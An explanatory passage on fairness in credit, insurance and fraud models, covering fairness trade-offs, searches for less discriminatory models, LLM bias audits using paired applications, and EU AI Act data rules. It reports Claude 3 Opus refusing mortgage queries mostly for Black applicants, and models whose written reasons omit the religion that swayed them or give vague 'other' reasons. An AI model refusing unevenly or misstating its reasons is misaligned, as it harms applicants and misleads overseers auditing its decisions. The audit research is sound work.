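Kleinberg and colleagues assumed that the decision-maker knows exactly what share of people with any given combination of features will repay, which is more than any real dataset could provide. So even perfect data would leave a lender to choose among fairness measures. Cleaning can reduce the conflict between those measures if errors in the records cause part of the gap in base rates, but it can't remove a real difference. Someone who only monitors decisions faces the same choice, because a model that passes one fairness test may have to fail another.

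### What fairness costs in accuracy

A lender may also worry that a fairer model will perform worse. Chhun, Fliche and Uri (2026), in *Algorithmic fairness in the financial sector*, a discussion paper by staff at the French financial supervisor, say that researchers disagree about this. Some think the loss is unavoidable, because groups that default at different rates can't get equal results without some wrong decisions. Others blame poor data and design, which a lender could improve to make the model both fairer and better at its job. Chhun and colleagues want lenders to show that they have looked for such improvements before claiming that a trade-off is unavoidable.

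Alcarva's study of 20,000 loan applications, published in July 2026, suggests that lending models can be made fairer with little loss of accuracy. Reweighing raised the disadvantaged subgroup's approval ratio to 0.85, from 0.67 with logistic regression and 0.58 with a neural network. It lowered AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random repayer above a random defaulter, by 1.1 points. The corrected model would therefore misorder about 11 more of every 1,000 such pairs.

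Alcarva also tried adversarial debiasing, in which a second program predicts each person's group from the model's output, and training penalises the model when those predictions are correct. This gave a ratio of 0.84 and an AUC of 0.765, compared with an AUC of 0.792 for the ordinary neural network and 0.734 for the ordinary logistic regression. A lender replacing an old regression scorecard could therefore get a model that is both fairer and more accurate, though less accurate than the best one it could have built.

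These results come from a single lender and use one definition of the disadvantaged group. A ratio of 0.85 would pass the four-fifths rule but not the stricter limit of 0.90. AUC is also a poor guide to the financial effect on a lender, because it averages over all possible thresholds and a lender uses only one. A 1.1-point drop in AUC could cost the lender almost nothing or quite a lot at that threshold.

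In *An experimental study on fairness-aware machine learning for credit scoring problems*, Giang Thi Thu, Doan and colleagues (2026) tested models on several widely used credit datasets and found that those designed for fairness balanced accuracy and fairness better than traditional ones. This makes it less likely that Alcarva's result was peculiar to one lender, though the public datasets in this field include some small and very old ones, such as the German data that Cruz and Hardt refused to use.

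### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Fairness can be improved with little loss of accuracy, partly because many different models are about equally accurate. Suppose a lender tests two models on 800 people from group A and 200 from group B. Each model makes 100 mistakes, and 60 of those are refusals of people who would have repaid.

| Good applicants wrongly refused | Group A (720 good applicants) | Group B (160 good applicants) |
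|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 30 (4%) | 30 (19%) |
| Model 2 | 48 (7%) | 12 (8%) |

Both models are 90% accurate, so training that optimizes only for accuracy does not favor model 2. Such pairs arise because many features carry overlapping information about repayment. Years in the current job and years at the current address might predict repayment about equally well, while only one of them differs much between the groups. A model can rely on one rather than the other merely because of the random numbers used to start its training.

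People in the field call a model like model 2 a less discriminatory algorithm. The idea comes from US law. As *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) explains, a firm can defend a model with unequal effects as a business necessity, but may still be liable if an alternative would serve the same purpose with less discrimination. Federal agencies have recently backed away from this doctrine. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) cites an argument that the firm, not the person suing it, should have to search for the alternative. This seems reasonable, since a refused applicant has neither the lender's data nor the means to train a rival model.

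A basic search has five steps:

1. Record the current model's accuracy and approval ratio.
2. Decide how much accuracy the lender would give up for a fairer model.
3. Train many alternatives, for example by swapping features, changing settings or adding a fairness penalty.
4. Discard those that are too inaccurate, and choose the one with the best ratio.
5. Test that model again on data that played no part in the search.

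Upstart and its monitor disagreed about the second step. Black and colleagues interviewed fair lending staff about the same point, and asked whether firms search at several stages of building a model or only at the end. Searching only at the end saves work, but by then the developers have already chosen the features and the type of model.

The last step guards against results that are due to chance. If a lender trains 100 models and keeps the one with the highest measured ratio, that ratio is probably high partly because of chance in the test data, and it will fall for new applicants.

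Firms object that a search for less discriminatory models could go on forever, because the next one might always be fairer. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) provides statistical tools for estimating how much further searching would help, so that a firm can show it has searched enough. For example, if each new model is an independent draw from the same process, the chance that the next one beats all $n$ so far is $1/(n+1)$. After 99 models it is 1%, and the improvement would probably be small. However, these estimates cover only the kinds of model the lender chose to try. If a lender never considers rent payments, more searching won't find the models that use them.

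Changing models also changes which individuals get loans. Under model 2, at least 18 more good applicants from A are refused loans. They could fairly complain, but the choice of model 1 was partly accidental, so they have no better claim to a loan than the people in B who were refused under model 1.

Looking at decisions alone won't always identify the better model, either. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes two credit-scoring models that made identical predictions for everyone in the data. Gender influenced one of them, while the other relied on facts such as income and tax history. The lender could not have told them apart by assessing their outputs on those data and would have had to examine how each one worked.

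### Better algorithms and better files

A more accurate model doesn't benefit everyone equally. In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) predicted default on US mortgages with traditional statistical models and with machine learning. They found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the switch to machine learning. When they put both kinds of prediction into a simple model of the credit market, machine learning increased differences in interest rates both between and within groups.

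They considered two explanations. The first, which they call triangulation, is that the model combines permitted features to infer people's group, and in effect scores them by that group's average. The second is greater flexibility, meaning that the model captures real patterns that a simpler one misses. Suppose an old model gives everyone who earns £25,000 a 90% chance of repaying, and a new one, more accurately, gives 94% to people with steady pay and 86% to people with irregular pay. If irregular pay is more common in B, a larger share of B's members get lower scores, even though the new model never identified their group.

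Fuster and colleagues attributed most of the change to flexibility. This finding counts against removing proxies as a solution, because irregular pay in this example does predict default. The finding is also consistent with Alcarva's comparison of a neural network with a regression, which used very different loans.

Blattner and Nelson (2021) found that a widely used credit score was 7–9% worse, measured by AUC, at predicting default for minority or low-income mortgage applicants than for others. Machine-learning models using hundreds of features from the same credit reports didn't close the gap. Adding minority status as an input helped little, because the main problem was how little information these applicants' reports contained.

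To estimate how much this harms people, Blattner and Nelson needed to know how risky the applicants near the line between approval and refusal were. US banks lend more freely shortly before government examinations of how well they serve local communities. The extra borrowers are people the banks would otherwise have refused, so their later defaults show how good the usual decisions are. Blattner and Nelson used these results to build the simulation in which equally precise scores cut the gap in approvals by about half. Nearly half of the extra approvals for minority applicants went to people who would otherwise have been refused even though lending to them made economic sense.

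This is the best case for working on data, since lenders and creditworthy applicants both gain. However, it is a simulation that holds each group's true default risk constant and leaves out how lenders set interest rates, so it is not a forecast of what a particular reform would do.

A more recent working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, finds that recorded risk factors explain most of the difference in refusal rates between minority and White applicants. The remaining gap is 1–2 percentage points, and risk factors the researchers couldn't observe directly explain at least some of it. Unequal treatment by lenders therefore seems to play a smaller part than earlier research suggested. But automated systems that don't use race were also less likely to approve minority applicants. If these applicants' credit scores are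 noisier, as Blattner and Nelson found, a lender could apply the same rules to everyone and still refuse too many creditworthy minority applicants.

### Who bears each cost

Every lending rule leads to some wrong decisions, and the choice of fairness measure affects who bears the consequences. Chhun and colleagues illustrate this with two groups of 100 applicants, where 80 people in group A and 50 in group B would repay.

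| Rule | Good applicants refused: A | Good applicants refused: B | Defaulters approved: A | Defaulters approved: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal approval rates | 20 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Equalised odds | 8 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Predictive parity | 4 | 12 | 4 | 2 |

Equal approval rates harm good applicants in A, who can't get loans, and defaulters in B, who get loans they can't repay. Predictive parity, which here also requires refused people to have the same default rate in each group, mostly harms good applicants in B. The totals in the table don't show which rule does the least harm, because the three scenarios assume models of different quality.

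The lender's own accounts reflect only part of these costs. The example lender's threshold of 0.9 is based only on its own £100 profit on a repaid loan and £900 loss on a default. Now suppose that a refusal costs a good applicant £400, because another lender charges more, and that a default costs the borrower £1,000 in fees and later difficulty getting credit. A good loan is then worth £500 to the two of them together, and a bad one costs them £1,900. Lending breaks even at a probability of

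$$\frac{1{,}900}{1{,}900+500}\approx0.79$$

If a default cost the borrower £5,000 instead, the threshold would rise to 0.92, which is stricter than the lender's own. So counting the applicant's interests doesn't always favour more lending. Whether it does depends on amounts that lenders rarely measure.

Chhun and colleagues see the same tension in European rules. Consumer-credit law treats loans that borrowers can't repay as the main danger, whereas the EU's AI Act puts more weight on wrongful exclusion. They recommend predictive parity when caution matters most, and measures based on who would have repaid when access to credit matters most. They think equal approval rates make sense only when the groups have similar risk.

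### Insurance, where risk sets the price

An insurer usually bases what it charges someone on how much that person is likely to claim. Suppose a motor insurer's customers claim £300 a year on average if their cars have small engines and £500 if they have large ones, whatever the driver's sex. The insurer charges each driver the average for their engine size.

| | Small engine | Large engine | Average premium |
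|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 400 | 100 | £340 |
| Men | 200 | 300 | £420 |

Men and women who pay the same premium cost the insurer the same on average, which is the insurance version of predictive parity. But men pay £80 more than women on average, so the insurer fails the equivalent of equal approval rates.

The insurer could remove the gap by charging everyone £380. Drivers with small engines would then pay £80 more than they cost, and a rival could offer them £320. Once they left, the insurer would be charging £380 to people who cost £500, and would have to raise its price. Chhun and colleagues argue more generally that a monopoly could charge everyone the same, but competition drives insurers to divide customers by risk. Alcarva's figures suggest that a lender can probably accept a slightly less accurate model even if its competitors don't, but an insurer risks losing the customers who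 cost it least if it alone evens out its prices.

A rule that binds every insurer avoids this problem. From December 2012, the EU Court of Justice's 2011 Test-Achats judgment barred insurers from using sex to set premiums or benefits, even where statistics showed a real difference in risk. Women have fewer car accidents, so the change moved some of men's insurance costs onto women. No insurer could win those women back by openly charging women less.

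The judgment restricts the factors insurers may use to set prices but doesn't require equal results. European Commission guidance says insurers may still use engine size, because it relates directly to risk, even though men tend to drive more powerful cars. They may not use a driver's height, which only helps to reveal sex. The £80 gap in the example would therefore be lawful.

Mistakes also have different consequences in lending and insurance. If a lender is too generous, the borrower may end up in debt, but a premium that is too low doesn't harm the customer, because the insurer or its other customers pay the difference. So one of the main arguments for caution in lending, that a refusal can protect the applicant, doesn't apply to insurance. Refusal can also be worse in insurance, because some cover is compulsory and a driver who can't get it can't legally drive. French law provides for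 central pricing offices that help to limit such refusals.

Monitoring one insurer's prices can also miss the people it never insures. Chhun and colleagues give the extreme example of an insurer that accepts only men. It could list equal prices for men and women, but no woman would benefit from them.

### Fraud checks, where a false alarm blocks an account

Banks also use models to detect fraud and money laundering. The people harmed by a mistake often haven't asked the bank for anything new, but find they can't use their own money.

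Fraud is rare, so most alarms are false even with a good model. Suppose 100 of a bank's 100,000 customers are fraudsters. If the model catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 1% of honest customers, it flags 999 honest people, or about 11 for every fraudster it catches.

The conflict between fairness measures also becomes more severe. In the formula for loans, let $p$ now be the share of customers who commit fraud, $TPR$ the share of fraudsters the model flags, $PPV$ the share of alarms that are right, and $FPR$ the share of honest customers it flags. Suppose the fraud rate is 0.1% in group A and 0.2% in group B. If the model catches 90% of fraudsters in both groups and its alarms are equally reliable, it must flag about twice the share of honest customers in B as in A, for example 2% instead of 1%. Honest people in B then face twice the risk of a blocked account because a few others in their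 group committed fraud.

The approval ratio would barely reflect this. If the bank blocks every account the model flags, 98.9% of A's accounts and 97.8% of B's stay open, a ratio of 0.99. The bank would do better to compare false alarms among honest customers.

Equalised odds looks like a better choice than predictive parity here. If the model flagged 1% of honest customers in both groups and still caught 90% of fraudsters, about 15% of its alarms in B would be correct, compared with 8% in A. That difference harms no honest customer, but equalised odds is hard to achieve, since normal behaviour may be harder to detect among people with short or unusual records, such as recent immigrants. A bank cannot simply tolerate more fraud to spare these customers, because they may be the victims of that fraud. FinRegLab (2024), an American non-profit research centre, told the US Treasury that the unintended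 harms of AI, including fraud and new barriers to inclusion, could be particularly high for underserved groups.

Outputs are easier to assess in fraud detection than in lending. A lender can't see whether a refused borrower would have repaid, but a bank that blocks a payment can ask the customer about it and often learns within days whether the alarm was false. Since nearly all customers are honest, the bank also has a good estimate of how many honest customers each group contains. It can therefore measure false alarms by group fairly well, provided it knows each customer's group. Missed fraud is harder to count, though victims report some of it.

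A bank that reports a customer to the authorities for suspected money laundering may never learn whether a crime took place. Its records then show mainly whom its staff suspected. If staff looked harder at some nationalities than at others, a model trained on those records will probably do the same.

Despite these risks, fraud models have attracted far less scrutiny than models that decide who gets credit, FinRegLab notes, although financial firms began using machine learning for fraud detection decades ago. The AI Act's high-risk category for credit scoring also excludes systems that detect financial fraud. The benefits of these systems are large. *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services*, a US Treasury report (Jensen and Laxton, 2024), attributes the recovery of \$1 billion in fraudulent and improper payments to machine learning that speeds up the detection of cheque fraud. That total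 does not show how many honest people had their payments delayed.

A bank can also reduce the harm without changing the model. It could hold a single payment and ask the customer to confirm it, and freeze the whole account only if the answer raises further doubts. The model would give as many false alarms as before, but most would delay an honest customer by a few minutes instead of blocking access to wages or rent money for a week.

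## Language models whose training data a bank cannot inspect

The example lender owns its 10,000 loan files, so it can check, reweigh or add to them. A bank that buys a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, doesn't own the model's training data. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers first train such a model on a huge and varied collection of data, and then they or their customers adapt it to particular tasks. Google trained Gemma 3 12B, one of the models examined in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026), on 12 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Developers usually disclose little of their training data, and they have finished training on it before a bank signs a contract.

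Even if the bank could inspect the training text, reweighing and similar methods wouldn't work on it, because it isn't a table of borrowers. The bank can still choose the data for fine-tuning, which trains the finished model a little further on a smaller collection. It can also choose the instructions and facts it sends with each application, and test and correct the outputs.

Few lenders are likely to let a language model make loan decisions on its own. Tripathy and Buckmann, who work at the Bank of England but write in a personal capacity, note that conventional models usually predict better than language models from tables of figures. Lenders have more reason to use a language model to read documents and pass what it finds to a conventional model, but any bias in how the language model reads them could still affect the decision.

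### Cleaning text

Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, built a set of programs that look for unequal representation and stereotypes in text. They tried it on 50 million tokens from news sites, Wikipedia and other web pages. For gender, the process has four steps:

1. A language model proposes words that refer to women or men, and a person removes the ambiguous ones. This left 142 words for each.
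2. A program counts these words and measures how far each group's share is from an equal share.
3. One language model flags sentences that may contain stereotypes, a second picks out features of their wording, and a program uses these to score each sentence and delete the strongest stereotypes.
4. A program rewrites some of the remaining sentences, so that "he is a software developer" becomes "she is a software developer".

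The measure in the second step is half the sum of the differences from an equal share. The text contained 592,243 male words and 235,461 female ones, or 71.6% and 28.4%, so the imbalance was

$$\tfrac12\big(|0.716-0.5|+|0.284-0.5|\big)=0.216$$

Görge and colleagues tried two versions of the fourth step. The simpler one swaps words at random. The other skips sentences about politics or history and uses a language model to choose each new word and check the result. One person then judged 100 sentences for each trait.

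| | Imbalance before | After simple swaps | Sentences handled correctly | After careful swaps | Sentences handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.216 | 0.121 | 40% | 0.080 | 77% |
| Age | 0.355 | 0.054 | 23% | 0.334 | 78% |
| Religion | 0.409 | 0.217 | 6% | 0.378 | 46% |

Carefully swapping the words for different groups worked well for gender but barely changed the imbalance for age and religion. Many sentences contain "he" or "she" without being about gender, whereas a sentence that mentions a religion is usually about that religion. Replacing "Christians" with "Buddhists" in a sentence about Easter makes the text more balanced but also makes the sentence false.

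Görge and colleagues then fine-tuned three small language models on the text they had cleaned for gender. They compared each with the original model and with a copy fine-tuned on similar, uncleaned text. On one test of gender bias, where zero is ideal, the largest model scored 0.112 originally, 0.077 after fine-tuning on the cleaned text, and 0.016 after fine-tuning on the uncleaned text. Many earlier studies left out the comparison with uncleaned text, so they may have credited cleaning with an effect of fine-tuning itself.

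The cleaning had a clearer effect when the models completed sentences about jobs. For jobs stereotyped as male, the largest model's imbalance fell from 0.290 to 0.026, while fine-tuning on uncleaned text left it at 0.304. But for jobs stereotyped as female, the imbalance was 0.245 after cleaning and 0.100 without it. The program had mostly changed men in the text to women, so the cleaned text contained more women in every job, including those the model already associated with women.

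We can't learn much from these results about what a developer could achieve by cleaning text before the main training. Görge and colleagues recommend this, but testing it would have been very expensive. Their cleaned collection had 18.7 million tokens, and Google trained Gemma 3 12B on over 600,000 times as many. The results are more informative for a bank, which can't expect a small amount of clean general text to undo what a model has already learned.

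### Language models compared with conventional methods

A bank that has its own labelled loan records may not need a language model to score them. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight conventional ways of reducing bias with eight ways of choosing examples to show a language model. The comparison used three datasets, including the records of 30,000 credit card customers. The conventional methods changed the data, the training or the decisions of ordinary prediction models. The language model, GPT-4o-mini, received each person's details as text along with 16 examples.

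On average, the conventional methods left gaps between groups 48–60% smaller than the language model did, depending on the measure, and predicted more accurately. For the credit card customers, with sex as the protected characteristic, their average accuracy was 81%, compared with 67% for the language model. The gap between men and women in the rate of favourable predictions was 1.2 percentage points with the conventional methods and 3.7 with the language model.

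Li and colleagues repeated part of the comparison, predicting who earns over \$50,000 a year, with four stronger models, including GPT-5. The conventional methods were significantly better in 46 of 56 comparisons. Developers have released stronger models since then, so this lead may have shrunk.

Earlier studies had reported better results for language models, partly because they used test sets with equal numbers from each group and equal numbers of good and bad outcomes. The gap in favourable predictions between men and women averaged 7.4 points on such a test set and was 16.2 points on people drawn at random from the same data. A bank's applicants won't be balanced like this, so the bank should ask what kind of test set a vendor used.

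Fine-tuning the language models on all the training records, instead of showing them 16 examples, roughly halved their gaps. Treating the records for bias first cut the gaps by about 40% compared with fine-tuning on untreated records, and lowered accuracy by about 2%. The fine-tuned models were still not significantly fairer than the conventional ones on any measure. But the result suggests that a bank's work on its own data can help when it fine-tunes a model on records of the decision it wants to predict. Görge and colleagues, by contrast, had changed general text and hoped the effect would carry over to other tasks.

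### Testing with paired applications

A bank can test a language model without seeing its training data by sending it pairs of applications that differ in one trait. Suppose the example lender is considering a model that reads applications and recommends whether to approve them. The lender takes 1,000 old applications and makes two versions of each, one with a name common in group A and one with a name common in group B.

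| | B version approved | B version refused |
|---|---|---|
| A version approved | 560 | 60 |
| A version refused | 30 | 350 |

The model approves 62% of the A versions and 59% of the B versions. Only the 90 pairs with different decisions help to show whether the name matters. If it didn't, those pairs should split about evenly. McNemar's test measures how uneven the split is:

$$\frac{(60-30)^2}{60+30}=10$$

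Chance alone would give a result above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so the name probably made a difference. The same three-point gap between two separate groups of 1,000 real applicants could easily be due to chance, because the applicants would also differ in income, debts and other respects.

Paired tests avoid two of the worst problems in assessing a lender's real decisions. The lender doesn't have to guess anyone's race, because it chose the names, or know whether refused applicants would have repaid. But paired tests detect only whether the trait itself changes the decision. A model could treat both versions of every application alike and still approve far fewer of B's real applicants because they have lower incomes or thinner credit files, so the lender still has to measure its approval ratio.

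Language models usually choose their words partly at random, which complicates testing. If a model approves a borderline application 70% of the time, it will give two identical copies different decisions 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). A tester can turn off most of this randomness, but a bank that will use the model with randomness on should test it that way. The bank can run each version of an application several times and include some identical pairs to measure how often decisions differ by chance.

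The hiring audit *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) used 24,024 pairs of CVs with names associated with Black or White people. GPT-5.4-mini gave different decisions in 1,775 pairs (7.4%), but these split almost evenly, 871 to 904, so there was no clear racial gap. The counts can't show whether the names or the model's randomness caused the differences.

The wording of a test also affects the result. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) signalled sex in several ways, such as changing pronouns, changing first names or adding a word like "male". In their hiring tests, Claude Sonnet 4 favoured women by between 2.8 and 5.1 percentage points, depending on the method. A bank that used only one method could over- or underestimate the gap.

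### The first mortgage experiment

Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, ran an early experiment of this kind on lending. They took 1,000 real US mortgage applications from 2022 and made six versions of each, one for each combination of two races and three credit scores. They then asked GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate.

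The model recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often when the application listed the borrower as Black. A White applicant's credit score would have to drop by about 120 points to reduce their chance of approval by as much. The approval gap was larger for weaker applications, reaching 13.3 percentage points for people with low credit scores. The model also suggested interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher for Black applicants.

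A real lender wouldn't normally tell a model an applicant's race, so Bowen and colleagues also tried names that most Americans associate with Black or White people. The gaps shrank to 1.3 points in approvals and 0.10 points in interest rates. Changing only the applicant's city, from the one with the smallest share of Black residents in the state to the one with the largest, raised the suggested rate by 0.06 points and didn't significantly change approvals.

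Adding an instruction to "use no bias" to the version that stated race eliminated the approval gap and reduced the interest-rate gap from 0.35 to 0.14 points. An instruction to comply with fair lending laws removed only about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the interest-rate gap.

All eight models in the study, from three developers, suggested higher interest rates for Black applicants, though two showed no significant gap in approvals and a third approved everyone. One of the more advanced models, Claude 3 Opus, often refused to answer when the application listed the borrower as Black, but almost never when it listed the borrower as White. These refusals may have been meant as a safeguard, but they would have made a bank that relied on the model serve Black applicants worse.

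### Do the gaps persist in newer models?

Results from the newer audits are mixed. In Tripathy and Buckmann's tests, Gemma 3 treated mortgage applications with Black-associated and White-associated names alike. Similarly, in the hiring audit, GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, had a racial gap of 2.1 percentage points, while several later models had gaps of 0.7 points or less, in the opposite direction.

Some newer models favour groups that people usually expect to suffer discrimination. Arcuschin and colleagues gave seven models 2,500 invented loan applications and found that Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate was 3.7 percentage points higher for people from minority religions. Where religion changed the decision, the model mentioned it in its written reasoning only 12.4% of the time. In one pair of applications, the model called the same level of debt a serious concern in one and acceptable in the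 other. A bank that checked only the stated reasons would probably have missed the bias.

In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) found much larger gaps. They took 8,373 real mortgage applications from areas where many residents belong to ethnic minorities. They then copied each application, replacing the area's details with those of a mostly White area of similar income in the same city region. Three of the four models refused the minority-area version significantly more often in most comparisons. The largest gap was 20.6 percentage points, for Hispanic areas in New York.

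Instructions didn't reliably help. Telling Llama 3.1 to ignore the neighbourhood cut its average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points, but telling it to act as a fair lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1. Telling Qwen 2.5 to follow anti-discrimination law raised its gap from 4.1 to 6.8 points. "Use no bias" worked with GPT-4 Turbo, but such instructions don't work with every model, so a bank has to test its instruction on the model it will use.

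These gaps may be larger than a bank would see. The applications left out credit scores, so the models had less information, and real lenders had already refused every application, so weaker applicants were probably over-represented. Each application also stated the area's minority share as a percentage, which a bank could omit. The four models were small, and the instructions were in a format that most of the models weren't trained on, which could have made the instructions less effective.

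The large gaps of 2024 seem to have shrunk or reversed in some newer models when a name is the only signal of race, but neighbourhood data can still produce large ones. None of these lending audits covers the strongest models of late 2026.

### What paired tests miss

A test of decisions alone can miss unequal treatment in the reasons given for them. Mistral, the fourth model in Agarwal and colleagues' audit, refused almost equal shares of the minority-area and White-area versions of applications. But where it refused both the Hispanic-area and White-area versions of New York applications, it gave "other" as a reason for 51% of the Hispanic-area versions and 8% of the White-area ones. Someone refused for "other" doesn't know what to fix or dispute. Across the four models, minority-area applicants got "other" significantly more often in 20 of 60 comparisons. Instructions against bias raised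 that number to as many as 35.

Bias may also appear only in realistic conditions. Test applications are usually short and tidy, while real ones come with letters, bank statements and employers' names, any of which could suggest an applicant's background. The mix of applicants matters too, since Bowen and colleagues would have found a much smaller gap if they had tested only applicants with good credit. Automatically written pairs can also contain rare combinations, such as the Hispanic-sounding name and Hindu affiliation of one of Arcuschin and colleagues' applicants.

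A tester also has to think of the right trait to test. Arcuschin and colleagues reduce this problem by having a language model read 30 sample applications and suggest traits that might matter. Their program then tests each trait on growing numbers of pairs and drops traits that show little effect. The more traits it tests, the stronger the evidence it requires. Across hiring, loans and university admissions, it found effects of Spanish fluency, English proficiency and formal writing that earlier researchers hadn't looked for. Some of these traits could be proxies for ethnicity or national origin.

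Even a model that passes may contain associations that could affect its decisions later. Tripathy and Buckmann compared the numbers inside Gemma 3 as it processed the two versions of each application. The decisions matched, but the internal difference between the versions grew through most of the model's layers. When the researchers amplified that difference and added it back at certain layers, many decisions changed, mostly in one direction. No ordinary application would amplify the difference this way, so the experiment doesn't show that the model would discriminate in normal use. The researchers could also bring out the bias by rewording the instructions or fine-tuning a tiny part of the model. Although they did this on purpose, it is a more practical concern and a good reason for a bank to repeat its tests after changing the instructions or the model.

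The vendor can also change the model, and the bank's earlier results may no longer apply to the new version. Models differ widely in how they judge the same applications. In Bowen and colleagues' experiment, the 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo approved 58% of loans, while the two Llama 3 models approved nearly all. The bank can keep a fixed set of pairs and rerun them at every update, and also at intervals in case the vendor doesn't announce one.

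### Dividing the work between developer and bank

Only the developer can change the original training text. Bowen and colleagues list some of the developer's options, such as leaving out text that is likely to be biased, adding sentences with reversed gender roles, and training the finished model to behave differently. If these work, all of the developer's customers benefit, and banks don't each have to deal with the same fault separately.

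A developer can't decide what counts as bias for every use. A model that helps historians or doctors needs accurate information about differences between groups, and some of that information would be improper grounds for refusing a loan. Unlike the developer, the bank knows its applicants, its lending policy and the documents it will send the model, and it can refuse to buy a model that fails its tests.

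It therefore makes sense for developers to be responsible for the training text and for banks to be responsible for the lending use, including any fine-tuning. For the bank to do its part, the developer would need to give it a description of the training text, test results by group, and notice before an update. In practice the boundary is unclear. Agarwal and colleagues leave open who is accountable when a lender relies on reasons that another company's model produced. US guidance on model risk doesn't settle this for language models because it excludes generative AI. The EU's AI Act places some duties on the provider of a high-risk system.

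A bank can limit the information about an applicant that it gives the model. In a separate test on 1,000 approved mortgages, Bowen and colleagues found no racial gap in the rates GPT-4 Turbo suggested, after allowing for credit risk, when the application didn't state the borrower's race. When it did, the model suggested substantially higher rates for Black borrowers, although they had fallen behind on payments about as often as White borrowers. A bank can remove names, addresses and neighbourhood statistics before it sends a file. Clues to race are harder to remove from a letter or a bank statement, because they may be in the same sentences as the facts the bank needs.

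## What the law and supervisors require of data and of outcomes

Whether a lender may rely on testing its outputs depends partly on where it lends. The EU will soon require lenders both to work on their training data and to monitor the finished system. British regulators concentrate on what happens to customers. US regulators did the same for almost fifty years, until 2026, when the federal government abandoned its outcome test for most kinds of credit.

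### The EU: from perfect data to reasonable effort

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, came close to demanding complete bias removal. Article 10 would have required developers of high-risk systems to use data that were "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". Companies that breached it would have faced the draft's highest fine, up to €30 million or 6% of worldwide turnover, the same as for using a banned system.

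Technology companies and their trade association, DigitalEurope, objected that no large collection of real data is complete or free of errors. The example lender's files wouldn't have qualified either, because they contain no results for refused applicants and the lender can't rule out that one of B's 400 recorded defaults belongs to someone else.

The member states' governments, negotiating as the Council of the EU, accepted much of this. In December 2022 they added the words "to the best extent possible", saying they wanted the requirements, including those on data quality, to be more technically feasible and less burdensome. The European Parliament asked for data that were "sufficiently representative". The Act adopted in 2024 combines the two phrases and lowers the maximum fine for a breach of Article 10 to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

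The negotiators relaxed the demand for perfect data but strengthened the duty on bias. The 2021 draft required developers only to examine their data for possible biases, whereas the final Act also requires them to address the biases they find.

The current wording has been in force since 27 July 2026 and appears in the European Commission's *Article 10*. Among other things, a developer has to:

- state its assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure;
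- examine the data for biases likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to unlawful discrimination;
- take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases;
- identify gaps in the data that would stop it from complying, and work out how to address them.

The qualification "to the best extent possible" applies to errors and completeness. The data must also be "sufficiently representative" and have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used. A lender uses its system on applicants, but its files describe borrowers, so the article covers this selection bias. The text doesn't make clear how much a developer must do about it. The developer might have to approve some applicants at random, or might only have to document the problem and try a cheaper correction.

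In its plain-language summary on the same page, the Commission says that the data must be "free of errors", without the qualification. The summary isn't legally binding, but it suggests how easily people can come to believe that the Act still requires perfect data.

### Which systems, and from when

An annex to the Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores. It also lists systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. It does not list motor insurance, home insurance or lending to companies.

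The duties for these stand-alone systems were due to start in August 2026. That July the EU adopted an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed them to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards that firms would follow weren't ready. A model already in use by then comes under the duties only after a significant change to its design. Lenders retrain often, so how many of their existing models come under the duties will depend largely on whether authorities treat ordinary retraining as a significant change.

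The Act divides duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has someone else develop it, and then sells it or puts it into use under its own name (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a copy of the Act marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026). A deployer uses a system under its own authority, so a bank that builds and uses its own credit model is both a provider and a deployer.

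### Using sensitive data to look for bias

EU data protection law makes it hard for a lender to compare outcomes across ethnic groups. It forbids firms to process data about ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation unless one of a few exceptions applies. Estimating ethnicity from surnames doesn't avoid the ban, because the EU Court of Justice has held that it also covers data that reveal such a trait indirectly. The ban doesn't cover sex and age, so lenders can test for bias on those under the ordinary data protection rules.

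The 2024 Act gave developers of high-risk systems an exception in Article 10 itself. The 2026 amendment deleted that paragraph and put the exception in a new Article 4a. The Commission had proposed the move so that deployers, and developers of systems that aren't high-risk, could use it as well. The main safeguards come from the deleted paragraph:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
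- The firm limits re-use of the data and protects them with strong security, such as replacing names with codes.
- It restricts access to authorised people, documents that access, and doesn't pass the data to other companies.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the storage period ends, whichever comes first.
- It records why it needed the data.

The condition on deletion suits a single correction better than continuous monitoring. A lender that has closed a gap and deleted its ethnicity data would have to collect the data again to check whether the gap has come back. The exception also doesn't oblige applicants to answer questions about their ethnicity.

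The exception covers detecting and correcting bias, not deciding who gets a loan. Under the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules apply from 20 November 2026, lenders may not use these sensitive categories to assess whether someone can repay. A European lender that meets the safeguards could therefore use ethnicity to reweight its training data, but it is hard to see how it could lawfully set a separate threshold for each ethnic group.

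### What the EU requires after release

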